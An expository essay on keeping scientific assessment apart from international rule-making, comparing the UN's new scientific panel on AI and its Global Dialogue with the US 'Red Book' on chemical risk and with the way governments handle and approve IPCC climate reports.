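# Separating scientific assessment of AI risk from international rule-making

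## What it means to separate assessment from rule-making

The United Nations now has two bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments discuss how to govern AI. The experts present their findings at the meeting and leave the decisions to governments.

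The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it will supply "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive analysis" and will not set rules or enforce standards. Climate policy has worked in a similar way since the early 1990s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science and must stay neutral on policy, while governments negotiate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC).

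Assessment means a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. Rule-making means that governments negotiate and adopt commitments, standards or treaties. The Global Dialogue does not itself make rules. The UN describes it as a forum and "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and existing rules come from elsewhere. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) lists national regulations, technical standards, procurement frameworks and bilateral agreements. But what governments agree on in Geneva or New York may later become part of such rules, so it matters who controls the evidence they see.

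Cash, Clark and colleagues noted in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that scientists want a line between their job and that of politicians because it keeps scientific work believable, and that politicians want it because it protects their claim to decide on behalf of the people they represent. The arrangements that keep negotiators from choosing an assessment's authors, wording or conclusions are called insulation. Insulation also has drawbacks, and it is hard to determine how much an assessment needs.

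### One risk, three sentences

Fraud makes a convenient example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, found that people misuse AI systems to generate content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. They added that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. This is assessment in its plainest form, a finding together with a statement of how firm it is. Now suppose that a group of experts, worried about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, wrote these sentences:

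- Fraud with cloned voices is likely to increase over the next two years.
- Losses would fall if banks called customers back on a known number before releasing large transfers.
- States should require banks to make these calls.

Police records and the falling price of voice-cloning tools would help test a forecast of voice-cloning fraud. A trial comparing banks that call customers back to confirm payments with banks that don't would help test whether the calls reduce losses. No data could settle whether states should require the calls, because that also depends on how much weight to give their expense and the delays to honest payments. Two experts could agree on the forecast and the effect of the calls but disagree about the law because one of them minds the delay more.

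The claim about losses causes most of the trouble in practice. Experts can compare the effects and costs of measures without recommending one, which is what "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" usually means. But their choice of which measures to compare already influences the reader. If they study call-backs and never consider making AI companies liable for the fraud, they give a government only one remedy to consider.

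An expert's policy recommendation is advice, and it becomes a rule only when governments adopt it. The UN has also commissioned such advice. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended policies, including the creation of the UN Panel. At the Panel's first meeting in March 2026, António Guterres told its members that the Advisory Body's work had been policy-oriented and that theirs was scientific (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

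### The Red Book

American regulators had fought over the same line decades earlier, about chemicals. During the 1970s new laws told federal agencies to protect the public from substances that might cause cancer, and scientists, companies and public-interest groups quarrelled over the decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Some critics feared that policy aims would distort the agencies' reading of the science. A bill in Congress and a plan from an industry body, the American Industrial Health Council, would have moved the scientific work to an organisation outside the agencies. Congress asked for a study of the idea. The outcome was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which soon took the nickname "Red Book" from its cover. (The Council is the operating arm of the US National Academy of Sciences.)

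The book divides regulation into two elements. Risk assessment uses the available facts to determine how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs policy alternatives and selects one, combining the assessment with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. A full assessment has four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a given illness (hazard identification), how the probability of illness changes with exposure (dose-response assessment) and how much exposure people have before or after controls (exposure assessment). They then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty (risk characterization).

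The committee did not believe that science alone could settle these steps. At the time, researchers had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animal tests. Assessors therefore had to extrapolate from animals to people and from high doses to low ones, and the data often did not settle which mathematical model to use. Choosing a model was partly a matter of policy. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to make them beforehand in written guidelines instead of case by case. The word "likely" in the fraud forecast raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious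 harm. It is for governments to decide how long to wait, but experts decide how to describe thin evidence, and their cautious wording can act as a recommendation to wait.

The committee's first recommendation asked agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them, but it did not ask for separate institutions. In the book's last chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, the committee declined to recommend any particular organisational arrangement, and it opposed moving risk assessment out of the agencies altogether. Its survey had found no clear evidence that the degree of administrative separation affected political influence on the science. Isolating the assessors also had drawbacks. They need to know which controls an agency is considering before they can calculate the exposure that would remain, and officials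 need to hear directly from them how uncertain a number is. A detached body would also respond less well to an agency's deadlines. The committee preferred procedural safeguards: a written assessment before any significant decision, and review of it by independent scientists.

The survey result is weaker than it sounds because the committee compared programmes in four agencies with different laws, staff and histories, and conceded that predictions about reorganisation were "unavoidably judgmental". The committee was also considering agencies in which one official is responsible for the decision. Negotiating governments have no such official above them, and each may have a motive to slant the evidence in its own favour, so the case for institutional separation could well be stronger between states than within one.

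The Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the distinction in 1984, according to EPA (2015). EPA (2015) also quotes a Red Book passage that assigns comparisons of the risks under different regulatory strategies to risk management, which fits poorly with later practice. In the 1983 vocabulary, then, estimating the fraud that would remain after call-backs could count as assessment, but ranking call-backs against other measures would not. Bengio and colleagues include more in their assessment, covering how governments and companies can manage AI risks but making no specific policy recommendations.

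In practice, the distinction may also have become stricter than intended. D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, told a later workshop that the book had "advocated conceptual distinction, not separation", according to the National Academies proceedings. He thought one could argue that health agencies had gone too far in keeping the two activities apart.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

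The committee distinguished assessment from rule-making to protect trust. It wrote that if people believe economic or political considerations have swayed the science, the assessment can lose credibility and the decision based on it may lose legitimacy. The perception alone is enough to cause this. Cash and colleagues group these two qualities with a third, salience, in their working paper and in the article that followed it, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). In their framework, information is credible if an audience sees it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and salient if it is relevant to the decision at hand. The process is legitimate if the audience regards it as unbiased and fair to different people's values and concerns.

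They explain salience, credibility and legitimacy by imagining scientists advising officials. When one scientist advises one official, the danger is that the advice lacks salience because it answers a question the official does not have. If a second scientist gives a conflicting answer, the official must choose whom to believe, so credibility becomes an issue. If a second official with other interests joins, legitimacy matters too, because both officials want to know who framed the problem and whose concerns counted. An international assessment involves dozens of scientists and officials, so all three issues arise.

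One government may find an assessment credible while another finds it suspect, because each audience judges for itself. Few officials can check the science themselves, so most judge by who took part, which organisation ran the process and whether interests seemed to drive the result. Cash and colleagues found that an assessment can fail if it falls seriously short on salience, credibility or legitimacy, even if it does well on the other two. Their example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its main intended audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions its assessors asked and largely ignored it. The more recent *From regional climate models to usable information* describes information as usable if it is salient, credible and legitimate enough.

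A change that improves one quality of an assessment can weaken another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Excluding officials removes that suspicion, but the assessment also loses their knowledge of what they need. Widening participation can make the process fairer, but it can also reframe the problem so that it no longer matters to some of the intended users. Sometimes one change improves several qualities at once. Bringing scientists from developing countries into an assessment dominated by rich countries can add missing knowledge, prompt more relevant questions and spread ownership of the result.

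In southwest Nebraska, where farmers draw on a shrinking aquifer, Cash and colleagues found an arrangement that held the three in balance. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion. Federal and university scientists built the model, with peer review. A local district manager and a county extension agent (an adviser who links farmers to university research) passed information between the two groups. The evidence for the framework consists of cases like this one, drawn from water, climate forecasting, agriculture and fisheries. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the balance, and they do not say where the thresholds lie, so the framework is better at explaining a failure afterwards than at predicting one.

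The UN Panel already faces this trade-off. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He called the balance between these needs a "fragile equilibrium".

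### Four points of contact

"Independent" is too blunt a word for comparing assessment bodies, because negotiators can touch an assessment at several places. Four of them matter most:

1. Who sets the questions?
2. Who picks the authors?
3. Who approves the text?
4. Who must receive the result, or answer it?

At each point negotiators may have full control, some say or none, and their influence over the same body can vary from one point to another. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* takes a similar approach to health advice, examining how the design of such committees affects the quality, relevance and legitimacy of their work.

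Who chooses the questions mainly affects an assessment's salience, meaning its relevance to negotiators. The General Assembly set the UN Panel's broad subject and limited it to non-military AI, but the Panel chooses the topics of its shorter thematic briefs. Negotiators who set every question can leave out awkward ones, but if they set none, they may get an assessment they hardly use, as happened with the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

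The Red Book committee let the head of an agency appoint the scientists who would review that agency's work, and admitted that this could appear to threaten their independence. It asked for outside nominations and barred the agency's own employees. The UN's procedure let governments make the final decision on membership. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

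The bodies differ most in how their texts are approved. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report, but the writers keep full discretion over its content. The UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Comments can still influence an assessment without being binding. The Red Book committee expected that an agency would ordinarily revise its assessment in response to serious criticism from reviewers, though it would be free to reject that criticism.

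It is less clear what happens once the assessment is finished. The Red Book committee wanted agencies to discuss important criticisms openly when they proposed a regulation, and it foresaw that a weak response might give grounds for a court challenge. The UN Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue each year, but the UN's description of the arrangement does not mention any duty for governments to respond. Governments also had little time to read the preliminary report before the first session. The Panel released it on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and the Dialogue opened five days later. Finlay (2026), who co-led one of the Dialogue's sessions, described the meeting in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* as the mechanism for turning the Panel's evidence into direction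 for policymakers. By November the Dialogue had new co-chairs, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that they could use the Panel's work to guide consultations for the next session, planned for New York in 2027.

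## Climate: the IPCC and the UN climate convention

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, and for its first two years it both assessed climate research and discussed what a climate treaty should contain. The treaty talks moved elsewhere in 1990, largely because some developing countries did not trust the IPCC as a place to negotiate. Governments have argued ever since about how closely its assessments should follow the negotiators' needs.

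### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a rise in global temperature greater than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had just seen through a convention on the ozone layer and wanted to move straight on to one for climate. According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), he could not because most of the Villach scientists came from rich countries, all of them attended in a personal capacity, and no coalition of influential governments yet supported a treaty that might force countries to restructure their energy sectors.

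In July 1986, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and a federation of scientific unions first tried a small expert group, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had six eminent members, no money and no duty to report to any government. It was thoroughly insulated from governments, and officials had little idea what it was doing. Two workshops under its name proposed limits on the pace of warming and sea-level rise. Agrawala thinks scientists had no standing to set such limits, because deciding how much change is tolerable is a value judgement. The group gradually became inactive after 1990. An advisory body without a budget would have struggled under any design, so its failure is only partly evidence against insulation.

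The IPCC grew out of a disagreement within the US government. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials", and the White House considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention, but wanted governments to help settle the contested science first. The agencies and the White House compromised on an assessment run by governments, which let the sceptics delay action and gave the others a route to a treaty. WMO's Executive Council took up the idea in June 1987, UNEP joined as co-sponsor, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988, chaired by the Swedish scientist Bert Bolin.

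Surprisingly, researchers came to respect the science produced by a body with such political origins. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC as an analyst, conjectures that the sponsors' interests diverged too much for any of them to run the panel, so each could accept open procedures and a respected scientist as chair. This is hard to test on a single case.

### The treaty talks move out

The IPCC began with three working groups, on the science of climate change, its impacts and possible responses. Just before the panel's first session, Malta had introduced a draft UN General Assembly resolution asking it to recommend elements for a future climate convention. The IPCC gave that job to Working Group III, which covered responses and was led by a US State Department official. In October 1989 WMO and UNEP added a small task force to turn the working group's ideas into measures that governments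 could accept. Tolba hoped to keep the preparations low-key and away from the General Assembly, as he had done with ozone.

Brazil and Mexico, among others, disliked this arrangement. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had attended the IPCC's first session, and the number had reached just 48 by 1990. They also thought climate policy was tied to development and not purely technical. They pressed for the UN General Assembly to take over and eventually won American support. In December 1990 the Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which first met in February 1991 and finished the UNFCCC in time for governments to sign it in June 1992.

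The governments that pushed for the split wanted a fairer place to negotiate, so it served the legitimacy of the treaty at least as much as the credibility of the science. It also had a considerable effect on the IPCC. According to Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, the separation strengthened the panel's view of itself as a scientific body, and its third working group, once a forum for debating policy, returned in 1995 under the blander heading of economic and social dimensions.

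Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the committee that negotiated the convention, told Agrawala that Working Group III's first attempt at treaty elements had saved the negotiators time, and that they could not have concluded the convention without the IPCC. Ripert was not entirely independent of the IPCC, as he had earlier chaired one of its committees, on developing countries. But Agrawala also found that the IPCC's findings on physical science had influenced governments most, while its summaries on impacts and responses had much less effect. The two groups responsible for those summaries faced greater uncertainty and questions on which values differed, and they reached less agreement.

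### "Neutral with respect to policy"

The IPCC adopted its governing principles in 1991 and last amended them in 2013. The current text (IPCC 2013) requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but allows them to deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors relevant to applying particular policies. Authors may therefore estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions, what it would cost and how it compares with a fuel-efficiency standard, but may not tell governments to adopt the tax. This leaves assessors more room to compare policies than the Red Book did.

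Mahony doubts that anyone can draw the line once and for all. His main example is the "burning embers" diagram, which first appeared in the IPCC's third assessment in 2001. The climate convention commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but nobody had defined "dangerous". The diagram used blurred bands of colour to show how different kinds of harm grow as the temperature rises. It was meant to supply the evidence and leave governments to judge what was dangerous.

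Government reviewers disagreed about whether the diagram kept to the rule against prescribing policy. An American reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge the danger came too close to doing so, while others found the diagram too cautious. During the next assessment, another US reviewer complained that the chapter verged on the "theological", and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C limit that politicians were beginning to discuss. In 2014 the United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed removing dotted lines from a later version of the diagram so that it would look neutral. These comments come from a few officials, but they show that reviewers could accept the same rule and apply it in opposite ways.

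A second criticism concerns the options authors include. Many of the emission pathways in the fifth assessment, which the IPCC completed in 2014, relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which involves growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Nobody had shown that it would work on the scale the models assumed. Critics such as Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden accused modellers of telling policymakers that their targets remained within reach. The technology has since appeared in national scenarios, and Mahony cites Beck and Oomen's argument that the IPCC had narrowed the range of routes governments considered. The authors had made no recommendation, but their selection favoured one remedy, much as in the example of banks and call-backs. Still, governments that adopted the Paris temperature goals would have needed some way to remove carbon from the air,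 and they might have arrived at this one without the IPCC.

Caution can also lead a report to understate risk. The IPCC's fourth assessment left out some extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain. Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that officials responsible for low-lying cities would want to know about a rise of several metres even if it was unlikely. Mahony concludes that the IPCC may have to modify or even abandon its aim of neutrality to become more useful.

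That goes further than his evidence requires. His cases show that no report is free of value judgements, but a ban on recommendations is still useful because it allows governments with opposed climate policies to endorse the same findings. The IPCC's leadership also does not appear eager to revisit the rule. The IPCC (2026) listed twelve priority topics for the overdue review of its principles, including author selection, conflicts of interest and the use of artificial intelligence, but not neutrality.

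### How a report reaches the negotiators

The convention has its own science body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). Its members are government delegates, who discuss IPCC reports and draft conclusions about them for the annual climate summit, the Conference of the Parties (COP). A government can consider the same finding twice, first in the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries line by line, and then in SBSTA. It often sends different officials to the two bodies. Agrawala noted that many developing countries left IPCC business to their weather services, which passed little of it on to the ministries for energy or the environment.

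At first the IPCC and the negotiators had trouble with timing. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who had succeeded Ripert as chair of the negotiating committee, complained publicly that the IPCC kept to its own programme and would not deliver what its clients ordered. He had counted on an IPCC workshop in April about the convention's objective, but the organisers postponed it to October, after his committee's August meeting. The IPCC was already meeting regularly with the convention's officials, and it began to produce shorter documents. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, a formal request from the convention's bodies can prompt a Technical Paper, which uses only material from existing IPCC reports and so needs no new line-by-line approval.

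Negotiators can also ask for a completely new assessment. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had fought for the lower figure, but there was little research on it, so the same conference invited the IPCC to prepare a special report on 1.5°C for 2018. Mahony describes that report as very directly mandated and framed by policymakers. Scientists still wrote it, so an assessment can be highly relevant to a negotiation without negotiators writing it, though they keep some influence through the framing.

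Under the Paris Agreement, governments also draw on the science every five years in a global stocktake of their collective progress towards the agreement's goals. The first stocktake ended at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, nine months after the IPCC completed its sixth assessment with a synthesis report. At that summit governments agreed for the first time to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Civillini (2024), in *IPCC’s input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash*, credits the sixth assessment with a prominent role in informing the stocktake. It is harder to say how much the assessment contributed to the wording on fossil fuels, since governments also bargained for two weeks at the summit.

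### To "welcome" or to "note"

The 1.5°C report reached SBSTA at COP24 in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Most delegations wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. SBSTA works by consensus, so the four objections blocked the wording, and the delegates closed the item without a conclusion. Governments had approved the report's summary, also by consensus, two months earlier in South Korea.

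Neither welcoming the report nor noting it would have obliged anyone to cut emissions. Welcoming a report means treating it as a sound starting point for further talks, while noting it only records that it exists. A government that had accepted the report's wording as a fair summary of the research could still refuse to base the talks on it. Civillini also reports that Saudi Arabia and some other fossil-fuel-rich countries have opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in the convention's negotiations.

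The summit later avoided the problem by welcoming the report's "timely completion" and inviting governments to use the information in it. The objectors had denied the report a formal status, which matters because negotiators build each decision on the language of earlier ones. The scientific text was unchanged, and any delegation could still cite it. So governments' approval of a report at the IPCC did not guarantee that they would welcome it at the convention.

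### The seventh assessment and the 2028 stocktake

The second stocktake is due to finish at COP33 in November 2028, and most governments want the three main volumes of the IPCC's seventh assessment by then. In January 2024 governments agreed that the final synthesis would appear by late 2029 (Hindustan Times, *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*), but they put off setting dates for the three volumes and have failed to agree on them at every session since. Robert Vautard, a co-chair, said that setting such timetables normally takes "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026)).

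The sixth failure came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables that delegates still had before them when the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
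| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The volume on physical science would be ready in time under all four options. The dispute is about the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions, which would both be finished before the summit only under the first and fourth options. Under every option, these two volumes would miss the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and delegates work through the evidence, because it ends in June 2028. They could only inform the political phase at the end.

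European countries, small island states and the least developed countries are among those pressing for 2028. Without the new volumes, negotiators would have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, which predate the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Adão Soares Barbosa, who represents Timor-Leste, asked what the reports were good for if they could not inform the stocktake. UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* describes an open letter in which nearly 120 of the 664 authors made a similar point. They promised to keep working, but warned that an assessment published after the decisions it is meant to inform cannot serve its purpose.

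India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time, partly for practical reasons. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, most of them work unpaid alongside other jobs, and governments must review thousands of pages. Researchers in poorer countries also take longer to get studies published, so an early cut-off date could exclude their work. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argued that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". The IPCC replies that just over half of the lead authors and editors come from developing or transition economies.

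Russia's economy ministry also objected on principle, saying that matching the assessment to the UN negotiations raised "serious questions" about the IPCC's independence and could turn science into support for a policy agenda chosen in advance. But ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations warned against "divorcing" UN policy from the panel's evidence, in a letter quoted by AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

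The Russian argument is the weaker of the two. The IPCC's principles list support for the convention process among its tasks, and it has produced special reports for negotiators since 1992. A deadline does not determine what authors will find. Vautard also said that the working groups had proposed completing approvals by September 2028 because of the expected workload, not the date of the summit.

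The practical objections deserve more weight. Agrawala observed in 1997 that developing countries had little data on impacts and on ways to cut emissions, the subjects of the two contested volumes. Those volumes would also put the most pressure on oil producers. The evidence is consistent with both a sincere concern about inclusion and a wish to delay, and motives may differ within the group. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called the debate a "stalling tactic" by some countries. But Vanuatu, which has few scientists to spare, cited inclusion in arguing for the faster timetable, saying that delay would deprive countries of information before important meetings.

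Whatever the motives, the dispute has shown that governments can influence an assessment through its schedule and budget, without changing its authors or text. At earlier sessions they left the dates open but kept the work going through the annual budget. In Addis Ababa they failed to agree on the budget too. The dispute continued at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave both the IPCC and the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). A party can leave the convention only one year after giving formal notice, so that withdrawal cannot take effect before 2027. No treaty binds members to the IPCC, so the United States can stop taking part at any time, as it had already done when its delegates stayed away from a session in Hangzhou in early 2025. It could also start taking part again, because the panel is open to every UN or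 WMO member.

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States had been its largest funder. By the Bonn climate talks in June, the IPCC had received 19 per cent of its approved 2026 budget, PINA (2026) reported. The shortfall makes the complaint about inclusion harder to settle, since these contributions also pay for scientists and delegates from developing countries to travel. In Addis Ababa, governments discussed funding two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, and the proposal failed along with the budget.

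Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and reached a partial deal early on 4 December. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), they agreed on the 2027 budget and postponed the decision on the timetable to the next in-person session, in Singapore in March 2027. They also held back money for some of the meetings the main volumes depend on, as UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026) reported. Authors can keep drafting, but if governments delay those meetings much longer, they will make a 2028 deadline harder to meet without voting against it.

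## Climate: how governments approve the IPCC's summaries

Governments influence an IPCC report most crudely through its schedule and budget. They also agree its outline, nominate many of its authors, comment on its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the underlying chapters, which can run to more than a thousand pages a volume, and governments accept these without debating every sentence. This insulates the chapters fairly well from negotiators. The summary is much less insulated, although it circulates far more widely and is the part that ministers and journalists quote.

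### From outline to acceptance

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline. Under the procedures in IPCC (2011), governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. De Pryck, who observed the panel's meetings from 2014 to 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that delegates already weigh single terms at this stage, and that oil-producing countries have opposed mentions of "fossil fuel". Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that, before the fifth assessment, the larger emitters resisted chapter headings that would have invited authors to examine how the climate talks sort countries into developed and developing. Authors can still decide how to treat the topics in an outline, and the dispute over country categories came back in 2014.

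Governments and participating organisations next nominate experts. Each working group has a bureau, a committee elected by governments, which chooses authors from these nominations and from other experts whose publications it knows. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions and genders, and some newcomers. Governments can give general guidance but do not choose the authors. Most of the people who draft the summaries still come from rich countries. Hughes calculated that 14 countries provided 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the working groups' summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone provided 34 per cent. Some developing countries therefore treat the approval session as their chance to challenge how authors from richer countries have framed the problem.

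Experts comment on the first draft, and governments join them for the second, with each government sending a single set of comments. Governments then submit written comments on the summary alone. Authors have to describe opposing views that have significant support, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Governments cannot dictate changes at this stage, but their comments show authors which sentences will meet objections. De Pryck notes that this can lead to self-censorship, although authors sometimes decide to keep a sentence and defend it.

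The approval session lasts about a week. Staff project the draft onto a screen, and delegates go through it a sentence at a time until nobody objects. Each section's authors sit on the podium, explain the evidence and judge whether proposed wording still matches their chapter. Delegates may complain that a sentence is unclear, is unbalanced or breaks the rule on policy neutrality. If they get stuck, the chair can send them to a "contact group", a smaller meeting co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The group then sends the wording it agrees on back to the full session.

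The IPCC, in its fact sheet on the subject, distinguishes three kinds of endorsement:

| Text | Endorsement | How governments deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | Approval | Line by line |
| Longer part of a synthesis report | Adoption | Section by section |
| Chapters and technical summary | Acceptance | As a whole |

When governments accept the chapters, they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. The lead authors remain responsible for the content. The one way the summary can affect the chapters is that authors may have to change a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary. They must list any such changes in writing.

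### What authors can refuse

Authors have little formal power in the approval session. The procedures provide only for consultation with the chapters' senior authors, to make sure that the summary matches the report. In practice, authors can usually block a sentence that misstates the evidence because, as De Pryck observes, the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a change without their consent.

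At a session in 2021, for example, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The word stayed, but delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts to which "unequivocally" most clearly applied. Jessica O'Reilly describes the exchange in her chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022), along with how Saudi delegates used the IPCC's technical vocabulary of confidence and likelihood to slow the meeting.

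Authors also benefit from a rule that lets a dissenting government put its view on record, for instance in a footnote, because few delegations want to appear there. According to Hughes, at a session in Madrid in 1995 the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban objected to text that a side meeting had settled in his delegation's absence. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, and Al Sabban told him that his job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country in a footnote.

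Neither protection helps much against deletion. If delegates agree to drop a true sentence, what remains is still consistent with the chapters, so the authors cannot call it wrong, though they can threaten to leave. John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but the authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". The footnote is also ineffective when the objectors include several large countries, as they did in Berlin.

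### Berlin, April 2014

The working group on cutting emissions met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve its summary for the fifth assessment. Representatives of 107 governments attended, according to the *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that observes IPCC sessions. At the time, governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and they disagreed sharply about which countries should make most of the cuts.

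The draft summary presented emissions by four groups of countries, from low to high income. The climate convention instead lists the countries it counted as developed in an annex, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for such countries. Many developed countries wanted to reopen this division, while some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it.

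Hughes collected the written comments on the draft, in which each side argued for different figures. One comment, which Hughes matches to the developed countries' position, put the developing countries' share of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010 at 48 per cent and rejected a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility. China's government complained that the draft dwelt on the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected both the longer record and emissions per head. A fair summary could have included the figures each side wanted, but they disagreed over which ones ministers should see first.

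A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Opponents of the income groups argued that policymakers would use the summary in the talks on a new climate agreement. Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries worried that the graphs would let industrialised countries reframe the discussion of how to share the burden. Delegates removed the figures and all the related paragraphs. Hughes counts four removed figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three figures and ten panels that grouped countries by region or income.

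The income groups stayed in the underlying report, which governments accepted. Many developing-country delegations attached conditions to their acceptance, according to Third World Resurgence. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, quoted a Saudi statement recording "substantial disagreement" with the groupings.

Authors then published the deleted figures in *Science*, with commentaries by Edenhofer and Minx and by Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi. The journal's editors asked whether the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, answered "no" in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), though he would have liked more agreement. Victor and his co-authors suggested giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, where governments have had less chance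 to tone down the language. Hughes considers the publication largely symbolic, since it reached scientists more than governments. The figures were available to anyone, but a negotiator could no longer cite them as part of a text that every government had approved.

A second dispute concerned the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had drafted it with Zou Ji, and they had revised it for months in response to governments' comments. Stavins described the dispute in a letter to the co-chairs, which he later made public in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). According to the letter, delegates reached the section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night and would not discuss it in the full session. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce an acceptable text. The full session approved the result at around three in the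 morning, with almost 75 per cent of the text removed, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Mach and colleagues, measuring from an earlier draft, put the cut at 66 per cent, from 677 words to 233.

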